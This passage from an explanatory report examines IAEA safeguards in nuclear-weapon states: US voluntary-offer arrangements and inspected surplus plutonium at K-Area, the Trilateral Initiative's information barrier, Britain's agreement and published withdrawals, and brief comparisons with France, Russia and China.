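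Particularly sensitive design documents can stay in the United States, where the IAEA may read them without taking copies to Vienna. A company that wants this treatment must identify the document and give its reasons, according to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*. The NRC then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA.

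Companies seem to use this procedure rarely. In its *Final Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, which followed a public notice of December 2025, the NRC estimates that it will receive no such requests in a typical year. This suggests that the four plants now reporting can supply the required information without much difficulty, but it does not show that their secrets are safe, since a company might not know what an inspector had learned.

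Access during an inspection is also negotiable. NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, a set of answers for plant operators, explains that the agreement lets the United States shield any activity, component or process it considers sensitive. The operator must still make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data by other means. For example, an operator might cover a machine but let inspectors measure the containers on either side of it.

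The United States protects classified information more strictly than trade secrets. The NRC tells companies to leave classified information out of the design questionnaire, while federal agencies decide case by case how to give the IAEA any commercial information it needs.

### What selection costs a company

After the IAEA selects a plant, the United States has 45 days to submit the plant's design information. An initial inventory is due within 30 days of the end of the month of selection. If the plant is to be inspected, the operator also has to find office space and storage for the inspectors, agree on where they can install their equipment, and provide escorts and records at each visit. NRC staff also attend. If an inspector arrives unannounced, the company must telephone the NRC.

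Under Article 14, the United States and the IAEA each pay their own costs. The IAEA pays for extra measurements that its inspectors request, and it reimburses other extraordinary expenses if it agreed to them beforehand. The company pays for the routine work.

The NRC estimates that the main part of that work, keeping the required accounts and control procedures, takes 780 hours a year for each selected plant, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. At the NRC's rate of $317 an hour, that costs $247,260. The rate is for NRC staff time, so a company's actual cost could be quite different. The NRC's *Summary of Information Collection Request* (2005) gave an estimate of 400 hours.

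A quarter of a million dollars is a modest sum for a company that runs a nuclear fuel plant. But the estimate leaves out the larger costs that worried Japan in 1967, such as production lost while inspectors verify a physical inventory. The NRC asked the four reporting plants for comments on its latest estimate and received none. The plants may find the burden tolerable, but it is lighter than the burden on a plant under full inspection.

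### The list and the four plants today

The NRC proposes a new civilian plant for the list once a company applies for a licence to build it. Federal agencies then check whether the plant is associated with activities of direct national security significance. If it is not, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress and then, if Congress does not object, to the IAEA.

Together with the Department of Energy's sites, the list had close to 300 facilities when the NRC last reviewed its pages in December 2020. NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) names the 249 that the NRC or its partner state agencies had licensed, or that had applied for a licence:

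| Type of facility | Listed in 2018 | Reporting to the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors, operating or shut down | 113 | 0 |
| Power reactors under construction or planned | 12 | 0 |
| Research reactors and critical assemblies | 30 | 0 |
| Separate storage sites, nearly all for spent fuel | 75 | 0 |
| Conversion plants | 3 | 0 |
| Fuel fabrication plants | 4 | 3 |
| Enrichment plants | 1 | 1 |
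| Laboratories and other sites | 11 | 0 |

The list makes the American offer look larger than it is, because it includes dozens of spent-fuel stores, as well as closed reactors and reactors that nobody had begun to build. But the four reporting plants are more important than their number suggests, because they included the only enrichment plant on the list and all three operating plants that made fuel for commercial power reactors. The enrichment plant is Urenco USA, and the fuel plants are Framatome's in Richland, Washington, Westinghouse's in Columbia, South Carolina, and Global Nuclear Fuel's in Wilmington, North Carolina. None of the four was under routine inspection. The only site in the country under routine inspection was a Department of Energy store of surplus plutonium at Savannah River.

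Several entries on the list exclude part of a site. The Westinghouse entry leaves out the areas used for tritium-producing rods. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, puts such rods into its two Watts Bar reactors to make tritium for American warheads, yet both reactors are on the list. Tritium is not nuclear material under the agreement, which covers uranium, plutonium and thorium, so inspectors could account for every fuel assembly at Watts Bar without examining the reactors' contribution to the weapons programme. The entry for Nuclear Fuel Services in Tennessee, which also makes fuel for the US Navy, covers only the facility that dilutes highly enriched uranium for civilian use.

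The Wilmington entry excludes the development and testing of laser enrichment, a newer method that could compete with centrifuges. This exclusion is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the offer, since the technology is advanced and commercially sensitive, and Australia had proposed full inspections for such plants. The government presumably excluded it because the technology is classified and could help other countries make weapons material. But the same was true of centrifuges in 1983, when the United States let inspectors into Portsmouth.

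Little has changed since 2020. In its latest statement, the NRC reports 256 eligible licensees, of which the IAEA has chosen four. The NRC consulted the same four plants as before. It expects the IAEA to add one more within three years but does not name it. X-energy's fuel plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is a plausible candidate because it will make a new type of fuel for advanced reactors. Nuclear News reported in November 2025 that above-ground construction had begun.

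The United States does accept compulsory safeguards in a few places. A separate agreement, made under the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and other American territories in the Caribbean. The NRC estimates that about six licensees must report under it. The United States could accept this obligation easily because these territories have very little nuclear industry.

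American companies that want to sell reactors abroad still have to design them for full inspection, because most of their customers will be in non-nuclear-weapon states. They have few chances to see such inspections at home. In 2026 NFASE, a programme for the American advanced nuclear industry, is taking reactor and fuel developers to Europe to see how IAEA and Euratom inspectors work in operating plants.

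## Surplus weapons material placed under inspection

IAEA inspections in the United States resumed in 1994, mostly at sites that had worked for the weapons programme. On 27 September 1993 President Bill Clinton had promised to submit fissile material "no longer needed for our deterrent" to IAEA inspection, according to the White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993). In practice this meant highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

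Clinton's offer was about disarmament, unlike Johnson's, which had been about fair competition between companies. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation writes that Clinton's offer was meant to show that the United States was dismantling weapons openly and irreversibly, and to emphasize its commitment to its own NPT obligations.

### From the weapons stock to the list

The Nuclear Weapons Council, a government body, determined how much material the military needed, and the rest became surplus. The United States declared 200 tonnes surplus and began planning to submit it to the IAEA, as Smith and Ferris (2000) report in *Cost Effective Measures for Meeting International Atomic Energy Agency Requirements*.

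Giving inspectors access to the surplus material was difficult. Some of it was in buildings that still did military work, so staff had to separate it from the weapons stock first. Fred McGoldrick, a State Department official, wrote in *US fissile material initiatives* that much of the material from dismantled weapons would still be in the form of weapon components, and that the United States had no plant to convert them into a less sensitive form. The government therefore started with material whose form revealed no secrets.

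In September 1994 the United States listed about 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and inspectors made their first visit the same month. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent enriched, so 10 tonnes contain at least 80 significant quantities. The agreement allowed the United States to withdraw the uranium after giving notice, but according to McGoldrick it told the IAEA that it would not withdraw the uranium for use in nuclear explosives. This promise did not rule out other military uses, such as submarine fuel.

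Four more sites followed. White-Horton and Lane give most of the dates:

| Site | Surplus material | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Tennessee | Highly enriched uranium, about 10 tonnes at first | Last inspection in April 2009; off the list in 2010 |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium, several tonnes at first | Plutonium went to K-Area; last inspection in September 2007; off the list in 2010 |
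| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Plutonium | Last shipment to K-Area in December 2002; site then closed and came off the list |
| BWXT, Virginia | 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium | Dilution finished in June 2006; plant came off the list |
| K-Area, South Carolina | Plutonium from the other sites | Still under inspection in 2020 |

The more than 600 inspections at Energy Department facilities took place at these five sites. White-Horton and Lane report the national total less consistently, as "over 700" in one place and "between 700 and 1000" in another. Adding the 209 inspections of the 1980s to the later 600 gives more than 800.

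The 50 tonnes at BWXT, a naval fuel plant in Lynchburg, were disposed of most conclusively, because they were diluted. To dilute highly enriched uranium, an operator blends it with uranium that contains much less uranium-235. One kilogram at 90 per cent, mixed with about 26 kg of natural uranium, makes 27 kg of reactor fuel at 4 per cent. Recovering the weapons material would require an enrichment plant. Inspectors who watch the blending can confirm that the original material no longer exists, which is a stronger finding than an intact seal on a container.

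Plutonium has no equivalent remedy. Even after it is mixed with other substances, a chemist can separate it again, so inspectors have to keep watching it until somebody puts it through a reactor or buries it.

### The plutonium store at K-Area

K-Area is a former reactor building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The reactor made plutonium and tritium until 1988, and in 1997 the Energy Department decided to use the building for storage. Puckett, Nicholas and colleagues (1999), in *Proposed Verification Regime for the K-Area Material Storage Facility*, described how inspection there could work. Staff at Rocky Flats would weld the plutonium into cans, measure the heat from each can to determine how much plutonium it held, and pack the cans in drums. At K-Area, instruments would measure the neutrons and gamma rays from each drum. Safety rules forbade opening the drums there, so these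 measurements had to be taken through the packaging, which made them less exact. Staff would then fix the drums to pallets, five at a time, with seals that report tampering by radio.

In 2020, inspectors were covering only about a quarter of the surplus plutonium in K-Area. *How To Maintain Effective IAEA Safeguards While Reducing Facility Impact* (Hasty, Butler and colleagues, 2020) records a first tonne under safeguards and a later addition of 1.8 tonnes, which together make 350 significant quantities. The building held about 11.5 tonnes of surplus plutonium that year, according to an Energy Department fact sheet that the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch (2020) obtained.

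At the yearly inventory, inspectors had an average of 12 drums measured for gamma rays and 14 for neutrons. More than 250 radio seals protected the main storage area between visits. Hasty and colleagues, who work at Savannah River, wanted to reduce the number of drums measured for gamma rays from 12 to four and remove 66 of the seals. Moving drums exposes workers to radiation, and the inspectors' presence limits other work in the building, including diluting surplus plutonium for disposal.

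They argued that the smaller sample would still give 99 per cent confidence of finding a defective drum if 3 per cent of the drums were defective. One year's measurements cannot do that. If inspectors pick 12 drums at random from a large store, the chance of including at least one defective drum is:

1 − 0.97¹² = 31 per cent

With four drums it falls to 11 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent takes about 150 drums, so the argument works only if measurements from many years can be combined. This requires seals that have kept the drums unchanged since the earlier measurements. In the year to February 2020, staff replaced 73 seals that had failed or had low batteries.

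Working seals and two decades of measurements give the IAEA good grounds for saying that this plutonium has stayed where the United States put it. The IAEA has no figure for the plutonium in American warheads, and the agreement gives it no means of getting one. Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility* reports that the Energy Department has authorised full construction of a plant for making plutonium weapon cores at the same Savannah River Site. The United States could make new cores from other plutonium elsewhere on the site without breaking the agreement, even while inspectors accounted for every drum assigned to them in K-Area.

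### Measuring plutonium without seeing the result

None of these arrangements could cover plutonium still in the shape of weapon components, because ordinary safeguards measurements would reveal details of the design. Converting all of it to other forms before inspection could take decades. To find a way to inspect it sooner, the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative on 17 September 1996, according to the Acronym Institute.

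The three parties decided they needed a new kind of agreement. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains why in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). Voluntary offer agreements let a state decide what to submit and let the IAEA skip inspections it can't afford. He thought neither was acceptable for verifying disarmament. Under the new agreement, each state would still choose what to submit, but it could not withdraw it afterwards, and inspection would be compulsory. The usual rules also entitled inspectors to measure every nuclear property of the material and take samples. Neither government could allow that for weapon components without breaking its own secrecy laws and Article I of the NPT, which forbids helping other states to acquire nuclear weapons.

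The technical experts concluded that every available measurement method could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. Their solution was an information barrier, a machine that makes the full measurement but shows inspectors only whether the item passes. According to Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, the machine had to determine whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether the amount exceeded a threshold agreed for the site.

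The operator places the closed container inside a large shielded box. A gamma-ray detector identifies plutonium and its mix of isotopes, because each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. Weapons-grade plutonium is generally at least 93 per cent plutonium-239. A second detector counts neutrons, which come mostly from plutonium-240, and a computer combines the two results. Suppose it finds 240 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6 per cent of the plutonium:

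240 g ÷ 0.06 = 4 kg

If the threshold is 2 kg, a green light means that the container holds more than 2 kg, but inspectors do not learn whether it holds 2.1 kg or 6 kg. A red light means that the item has failed. If anyone opens the box, a security circuit shuts the system down.

The main difficulty was that both the host state and the IAEA had to trust the machine, which would show a green light when a container passed inspection. The host state had to be sure that the machine leaked no secrets, so it would build the machine on its own territory and certify it. The IAEA had to be sure that the state had not built the machine to show green for an empty container, but it couldn't use its normal equipment checks. Shea called this problem, known as authentication, the IAEA's most challenging task. The plan included testing the machine on reference samples of plutonium, some of which should pass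 and some fail. These tests would expose a machine that always showed green, though perhaps not one with a hidden switch. The parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but they were still arguing about authentication when the project ended.

Even a machine that everybody trusted would have shown only that a container held a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The Initiative did not include confirming that an object had the properties of a weapon component, a further step that could help verify the dismantling of warheads.

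### Why the Trilateral Initiative went unused

The American and Russian governments declared in September 2002 that the feasibility study had fulfilled its mandate, after six years and 98 joint events by the count in *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014). They announced further three-way discussions, which never took place. No Russian weapons material came under IAEA inspection through the scheme. Officials had hoped to place the American plutonium at K-Area under the new agreement, but the IAEA inspected it under the old voluntary one.

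Mayhew mainly blames politics, because the two governments lost interest before the technical and legal work was complete. The parties had not settled authentication, the cost, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year, or what would count as irreversible. They had not decided whether a state could swap submitted plutonium for an equivalent amount from elsewhere. Mayhew thinks they could probably have resolved all this with more time.

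Later work partly supports him. American and Russian laboratories kept developing the prototype, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, whose job was to protect Russian secrets. The harder part of the problem remained unsolved, because the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the machine for itself.

### Surplus plutonium for reactor companies

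In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US Energy Department to stop diluting surplus plutonium for burial in New Mexico, except where the department has legal obligations to South Carolina. That October, the department offered 19.7 tonnes to industry for reactor fuel. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025), 15.3 tonnes of this is oxide and 4.4 tonnes is metal, and about 7.1 tonnes of the total is weapons-grade.

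The department later chose five companies, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear, and began negotiating with them on 27 May 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). In September three public interest groups announced a legal demand for an environmental review, according to *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026), reposted by nuclear-news. The groups describe all 19.7 tonnes as weapons-grade, which conflicts with the panel's figures. The difference matters less for safeguards than it seems, because a significant quantity is 8 kg regardless of grade, and the offer covers more than 2,400 of them.

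The panel's account and the department's announcement leave unclear whether the 2.8 tonnes under inspection at K-Area are part of the offer. If not, the material may stay in the store or be sent for dilution under the South Carolina exception. If so, a company would eventually move it to a processing plant, and inspection would continue only if the United States listed that plant and the IAEA selected it.

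Selection is far from certain, since the IAEA has selected only a small share of the listed American plants. The Department of Energy promises "legally binding safeguards" and independent oversight, but its announcement does not mention the IAEA, and American officials also use the word "safeguards" for their own domestic controls. According to the NRC, K-Area was the only American facility under routine inspection in 2020. Routine inspection in the United States could therefore stop if all the inspected plutonium moved to a plant that the IAEA had not selected.

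Selecting the plant would keep inspectors involved but make their job harder. In K-Area they check sealed drums. At a fuel plant, workers would open the cans and process the plutonium as powder, metal or liquid, so inspectors would have to rely on the accountancy that works badly for large flows. An error of 0.5 per cent in measuring 2.8 tonnes is 14 kg, nearly two significant quantities. Inspection would become easier once the fuel had been through a reactor, because the remaining plutonium would be contained in radioactive spent fuel.

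## The United Kingdom's agreement and its published withdrawals

Britain carried out its 1967 offer sooner than the United States did. It signed an agreement with the IAEA and Euratom on 6 September 1976, which entered into force on 14 August 1978, according to the IAEA's notice of termination (2021). *BREXATOM* (2019), a research paper on Britain's departure from Euratom, notes that this was the first such agreement by a nuclear-weapon state. Euratom was a party because it had inspected all British civil nuclear plants since Britain joined the European Community in 1973.

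Britain left Euratom when it left the European Union, so it needed a new agreement with the IAEA alone. They signed one in June 2018, which the IAEA published as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021). The agreement took effect at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, when the old one ended, so the IAEA never lost its right to inspect. It repeats the old wording on what the government may exclude from safeguards.

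### What Britain accepts

Under Article 1, Britain accepts safeguards on the nuclear material in all its facilities, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". It gives the IAEA a list of the plants, or parts of plants, that it has not excluded, and may later remove any of them for national security reasons after giving notice. This wording gives the British government less freedom than the American one, which may remove plants "as it deems appropriate", but the difference is small in practice because the British agreement does not define its exclusion either.

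Article 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to apply safeguards at the plants it has selected from the list. The IAEA has fewer rights at the other listed plants, but it may visit them for limited purposes, such as checking their design, and Article 76 requires Britain to keep sending it the information it needs about them. The IAEA receives accounts for the whole of Britain's declared civil industry, an advantage over the American arrangement, in which most listed plants send no reports.

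Article 14 governs withdrawals and works much like the American clause. Britain can withdraw any quantity of material from safeguards for national security reasons and only has to notify the IAEA beforehand.

John Moore, an energy minister, told Parliament in 1983 that the agreement "was not intended to provide an assurance to other Governments" that civil material would stay out of defence work (Hansard, 1983). He added, however, that Britain could not withdraw material that a foreign supplier had sold to it for civil use only.

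Under Article 19, if the IAEA's Board finds that inspectors cannot verify the material in a selected plant, it may call on Britain to fix this immediately. The Board does not have to prove that any material is missing, so locking inspectors out of a plutonium store could be enough. If Britain does not act within a reasonable time, the Board may report it under the IAEA's Statute, though Britain, like the United States, has a veto in the Security Council. Article 19 does not cover notified withdrawals or plants that the IAEA has not selected.

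The agreement lasts as long as Britain belongs to the NPT, unless either side ends it under Article 25. That article lets a side withdraw with six months' notice if, after consultation, it considers that the agreement can no longer serve its purpose. The preamble, like that of the American agreement, gives the purpose as encouraging countries to join the NPT. Nearly every country has now joined, so a British government that wanted to end the agreement could argue that this purpose has been achieved.

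### Who inspects British plants

While Britain was in Euratom, international inspectors covered the whole civil industry. In 2014 Euratom carried out about 220 inspections in Britain, which took about 1,000 days of inspectors' work, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017). Its checks applied to more than 100 facilities and other holders of nuclear material. Inspectors were at Sellafield, the large reprocessing site in north-west England, three weeks out of every four. They visited some small holders only once in several years.

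Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has taken over this work. Its inspectors made 20 site inspections in 2025, according to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*. They found no need for formal action after 18 and asked for improvements after the other two. ONR also assessed every accounting report that operators submitted. The civil industry has 67 material balance areas, and more than 130 universities, research centres and small businesses have lighter duties. ONR sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports in 2025, containing about 500,000 lines of accounts.

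The drop from 220 inspections to 20 is large, even though the two bodies may count and plan inspections differently. The change in who inspects probably matters more. The government's own factsheet called it a "fundamental principle" that international inspectorates, independent of the country, should do the verification. Euratom met that standard at every civil plant. ONR can find an operator's mistakes, but a foreign government that distrusts Britain has little reason to trust a British regulator. David Lowry, a critic of British nuclear policy, warned a House of Commons committee that the new arrangement would increase suspicion among NPT members (Lowry, in *Britain continues to make a mockery of non-proliferation*).

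The IAEA is now the only international inspectorate with routine access. It made 31 inspections in 2025, at four selected facilities on two sites. ONR does not name the sites. In 2017 the selected plants included plutonium stores at Sellafield and the centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst in north-west England, so these are probably still the two sites.

The IAEA seems to have chosen Capenhurst and the Sellafield stores for different reasons. Capenhurst belongs to Urenco, and inspecting it keeps the inspection burden roughly equal across the company's European plants. No foreign competitor needs reassurance about the Sellafield stores, but they hold separated plutonium, which could be made into a bomb relatively quickly. Capenhurst also houses a new safeguards training centre, which ONR helped to set up with Urenco and the IAEA.

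### Differing records and moving plutonium

One purpose of a routine inspection is to check that a state's reports match the records at the plant. ONR acknowledges differences between the records at British sites and the reports it has sent to the IAEA, and says it is still helping the agency understand them.

ONR says the figures change when it converts information from the form required by British regulations to the form required by the IAEA agreement. This is plausible, because operators report under rules that Parliament made for leaving Euratom, while the IAEA's format comes from the agreement. The differences do not suggest that any material is missing. But ONR does not publish their size, and it is explaining discrepancies in reports that it prepared itself. ONR also says the IAEA has raised no significant issues about its inspections in Britain.

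From 2028, workers at Sellafield are due to take cans of plutonium out of their present stores, repackage or treat the contents, and send them to a newer building, the Sellafield Product and Residue Store. If the IAEA did not select that building, plutonium now under inspection would gradually move out of the inspectors' reach. Britain would not have to notify a withdrawal, because the plutonium would still be in a listed civil plant. The government and the IAEA have therefore agreed that the IAEA will select the new store too.

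This is a better prospect than that of the American surplus plutonium, which may go to companies' plants that no one has promised the IAEA will inspect. However, ONR's report mentions only the selection of the store, not of the treatment plant. If the treatment plant remains unselected, inspectors will probably have to measure the plutonium again when it arrives at the store, because they will not have followed it through treatment.

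Opening the cans also makes inspection more expensive. The agreement sets the yearly maximum for a plant handling plutonium, in days of work by one inspector, at:

**maximum = 30 × √E**

For plutonium, E is the weight in kilograms. A plant with 10 tonnes has an E of 10,000, so the IAEA may spend up to 3,000 inspector-days there, equivalent to ten inspectors working a full year. For a sealed store, the maximum is 50 inspector-days, however much plutonium it holds.

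### Reactors that made both electricity and plutonium

The agreement assumes that officials can tell civil material from military material, which was difficult for much of Britain's nuclear history. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, founded in 1954, ran both programmes, and according to the Ministry of Defence's history *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000), nobody at the time thought the mixing was significant. The weapons laboratory at Aldermaston also developed fuel for civilian research reactors.

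Calder Hall, on the Sellafield site, began operating in 1956, and Chapelcross in southern Scotland followed in 1958. Each had four reactors that supplied electricity to the grid and plutonium to the weapons programme. The operators decided which product to favour by choosing when to remove the fuel. The plutonium in fuel removed early is fairly pure plutonium-239, which weapon designers prefer. Fuel left in longer yields more electricity, but its plutonium contains more of the heavier isotopes. Britain calls plutonium weapons-grade if it contains no more than 8 per cent plutonium-240. An inspector could not tell which product the operators were favouring by looking at the reactors alone, because the equipment was the same in either case.

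The fuel then went to the same reprocessing plant at Sellafield as fuel from the purely civil power stations. At first the plant processed military fuel separately, to keep the weapons-grade plutonium pure. When it processed civil and military fuel together, the accountants credited each customer with a share of the plutonium. The ministry's history compares this to a bank, which tracks each customer's balance but not individual notes. Britain could therefore say how much plutonium belonged to the civil programme, but not which plutonium came from a civil reactor.

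When international safeguards began, the government excluded both stations, the uranium supplied to them and the about 4 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium they produced. The Ministry of Defence says it never needed this plutonium for weapons. The government excluded it mainly to hide the size of the weapons-grade stock. Foreign analysts could estimate how much plutonium the eight reactors were capable of producing, and knowing how much reactor-grade plutonium they had produced would have helped analysts estimate the weapons-grade plutonium.

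Any inspection system that covers only one side of a shared industry has a weakness, because accurate civil figures can reveal military ones. This gives the government a reason to exclude more than its weapons material.

### Plutonium for the United States

Britain also sent plutonium abroad. Under a defence agreement of 1958, it supplied the United States with about 5.4 tonnes between 1960 and 1979. In return it received 6.7 kg of tritium and 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, all for defence. The exchanges, known as Barters A, B and C, drew on different reactors:

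| Exchange | Years | Plutonium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter A | 1960–69 | 0.5 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross |
| Barter B | 1964–69 | 4.1 tonnes | Partly from civil power stations |
| Barter C | 1975–79 | 0.8 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross |

In 1964 the United States promised not to use plutonium from Britain's civil reactors in weapons. The Ministry of Defence considers it very unlikely that any had gone into American weapons before then, but concedes that no records exist to prove it. Even if the United States kept its promise, Britain had still given civil plutonium in partial exchange for military material.

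The Ministry of Defence's own accounts differ on what happened to the rest. Its shorter report, *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, says that the United States gave assurances that no British plutonium sent since 1964 went into American weapons. But *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the full history behind it, says that some of the Barter C plutonium did. It explains that the 1964 undertaking applied only to civil plutonium and that all of Barter C came from the military reactors. The shorter report therefore overstates the assurance the United States gave.

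Moore's 1983 answer has a similar problem. He said the exports had taken place before Euratom safeguards and the IAEA agreement came into effect. That was true of the civil plutonium, which had left by 1969, but Barter C continued until 1979.

### Withdrawals before 1998

For years the government would not say how often it used Article 14. In 1989 a minister, Michael Spicer, told Parliament that some material had been withdrawn temporarily, while it was processed in plants outside safeguards, and some permanently. He said that giving details would not be in the public interest (Hansard (1989)). The following year another minister said that the IAEA and Euratom received the details "on a strictly confidential basis" (Hansard (1990)).

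In 1994 the government told Llew Smith, a Labour member of Parliament who asked about the withdrawals repeatedly, that it had given 571 notices of withdrawal since May 1979, according to Hansard's *Safeguards Agreement*. Only 46 of these dated from 1990 or later (Hansard (1993)), so the average had fallen from nearly 50 a year in the 1980s to about 12. By July 1998 the total was 591, an increase of about four or five a year (Hansard (1998)).

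Seventy of the notices up to 1994 involved plutonium. The minister said that these covered either small samples or temporary transfers to or from the civil programme, with no net transfer of plutonium out of safeguards (Hansard, 1994).

A net figure does not show whether plutonium of one grade was exchanged for another. If 50 kg goes to a military site and 50 kg of a different grade comes back, the net transfer is zero. There is no evidence that Britain used such exchanges to improve its weapons plutonium, and Moore had said in 1983 that no plutonium from the main civil power stations had ever left safeguards. But an outsider could not have determined whether Britain had done so from a count of notices or a balance in kilograms.

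### The 1998 defence review

In July 1998 a new government published a review of defence policy that changed much of this. Britain became the first nuclear-weapon state to announce the total size of its nuclear material stocks outside safeguards, and it declared part of them surplus. It set out the figures in a letter to the IAEA, published as the IAEA's *Communication Received From the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1998):

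| Material | Outside safeguards | Moving into safeguards | Remaining outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 7.6 tonnes | 4.4 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium | 21.9 tonnes | None | 21.9 tonnes |
| Other uranium | 15,000 tonnes | Over 9,000 tonnes | Under 6,000 tonnes |

Britain was to place 4.4 tonnes of the plutonium, more than half, under safeguards. Of this, 4.1 tonnes was reactor-grade plutonium that the ministry had never needed for weapons, and only 0.3 tonnes was weapons-grade. The 3.2 tonnes left outside safeguards amounted to 400 significant quantities. Britain also no longer needed all its highly enriched uranium for weapons, but it kept the excess as fuel for nuclear submarines.

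The less sensitive material was transferred quickly. According to Hansard (2000), the reactor-grade plutonium and about 9,000 tonnes of uranium were under safeguards at civil sites by the end of August 1998. The weapons-grade plutonium had to leave Aldermaston before it could come under safeguards, and in March 2000 officials were still arranging to move it to Sellafield.

In 1995 Britain announced that it no longer produced plutonium or highly enriched uranium for explosives, and Calder Hall then came under safeguards. Chapelcross remained outside because it still made tritium for warheads. From 1998, however, its spent fuel came under safeguards as soon as it reached Sellafield, and all planned reprocessing and enrichment in Britain took place under safeguards. The government reserved the right to resume unsafeguarded production until an international treaty banned it.

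The review also promised a history of the plutonium Britain had made for defence. The resulting audit found that Aldermaston had received 16.83 tonnes since the start of the programme and had sent away or used 13.61 tonnes. That should have left 3.22 tonnes, but the laboratory and the armed forces had 3.51 tonnes. The difference of 0.29 tonnes is only 1.7 per cent of what Aldermaston received, but it equals 36 significant quantities.

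In this case there was more plutonium than the records showed, and the ministry blames poor record-keeping in the 1950s and early 1960s. It doubts that any country with such a programme will ever account for all its material without error. If Britain opened its military sites to inspectors, they could measure the plutonium they found, but they could not be sure from the records that they had found all of it.

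### The yearly figures

The government kept its legal right to withdraw material from safeguards, but promised to withdraw only small quantities of material unsuitable for nuclear explosives, none of it for weapons, and to publish the details. Smith asked whether it would publish them before the material left. The defence secretary, George Robertson, said it would not, and that the figures would appear once a year (Hansard (1998)). In July 2000 a minister also placed a study of past withdrawals in the House of Commons library, with quantities and reasons for each year (Hansard (2000)). Ministers had refused to give Parliament this kind of detail ten years earlier.

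ONR now issues the figures in the same format. Those for five recent years come from its *Withdrawals for 2015*, *Withdrawals for 2017*, *Withdrawals for 2018*, *Withdrawals for 2024* and *Withdrawals for 2025*:

| Year | Notices for depleted uranium | Depleted uranium | Highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 18 | About 276 kg | None |
| 2017 | 23 | 491 kg | 2 g |
| 2018 | 25 | 516 kg | 1.6 g |
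| 2024 | 33 | 586 kg | None |
| 2025 | 26 | 408 kg | None |

Depleted uranium is what remains after an enrichment plant has removed much of the uranium-235. It is dense and stops radiation well, so manufacturers build it into shielded containers. In 2024 and 2025, staff at defence sites borrowed such containers while they replaced old radioactive sources. Since these withdrawals were temporary, the same container may be counted more than once, and the yearly totals do not show a growing military stock.

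Britain withdrew other materials in tiny amounts for laboratory analysis. One notice in 2025 covered 5 g of uranium, and two others covered less than a milligram of plutonium and uranium. ONR explains that no facility outside safeguards has these materials in such small, specialised forms, so the defence sites get them from civil suppliers. The 2 g of highly enriched uranium withdrawn in 2017 was less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity.

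The number of notices is a poor guide to their importance. Britain gave 29 in 2025, compared with 20 from May 1997 to the end of 1999, but nothing on the 2025 list would be useful for making a bomb.

Other governments would know much less without these statements, because the IAEA is bound by the same confidentiality rule as in the United States. Outside readers cannot check ONR's figures, but IAEA staff can to some extent, because they receive a notice before each withdrawal and reports of stock changes from every listed plant. If ONR published 408 kg and the notices added up to 4,000 kg, the staff would see the difference and could tell the Board. At the four selected facilities, inspectors can also measure the remaining material and see whether more has gone than Britain reported. At the other plants, they depend mainly on records that only ONR routinely inspects. IAEA staff do not follow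 the material to the defence site to see what happens to it.

The promise to keep withdrawals small is also only a policy, which a later government could drop without breaking the agreement. In 2000 Smith asked the government to negotiate the removal of Article 14, and the minister refused, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Materials Safeguards*. Britain kept the right to make large withdrawals when it negotiated the agreement that replaced the one with Euratom, although by then it had published nearly twenty years of trivial ones.

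## The agreements of France, Russia and China

France, the Soviet Union and China made no offer in 1967. France signed an agreement with the IAEA in 1978, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1988. West Germany, Italy and Japan had ratified the NPT by the time France signed, so France, the Soviet Union and China were not trying to bring them into the treaty. France and China did not join it until 1992. Each had its own reason for letting inspectors in, and all three offered less than the United States and Britain had.

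Under all three agreements, the state is free to choose which civil plants to list, and the IAEA then selects plants from that list. The state can remove a plant or withdraw material by notifying the IAEA, normally in advance. Unlike Britain, it doesn't have to give national security as the reason.

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it makes in the nuclear-weapon states, but its annual report names the plants. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) summarises the list for 2022, which appears here beside the main differences between the agreements:

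| | France | Soviet Union, now Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | September 1981 | June 1985 | September 1989 |
| What the state offers | Material it designates, in plants it lists | Some civil plants | Some civil plants |
| Reports from listed plants that the IAEA has not selected | Yes | No | No |
| Arbitration of disputes | If any party asks | Only if both sides agree | Only if both sides agree |
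| Under safeguards in 2022 | Enrichment plant, reprocessing plant, fuel fabrication plant | One store | One power reactor, one enrichment plant |
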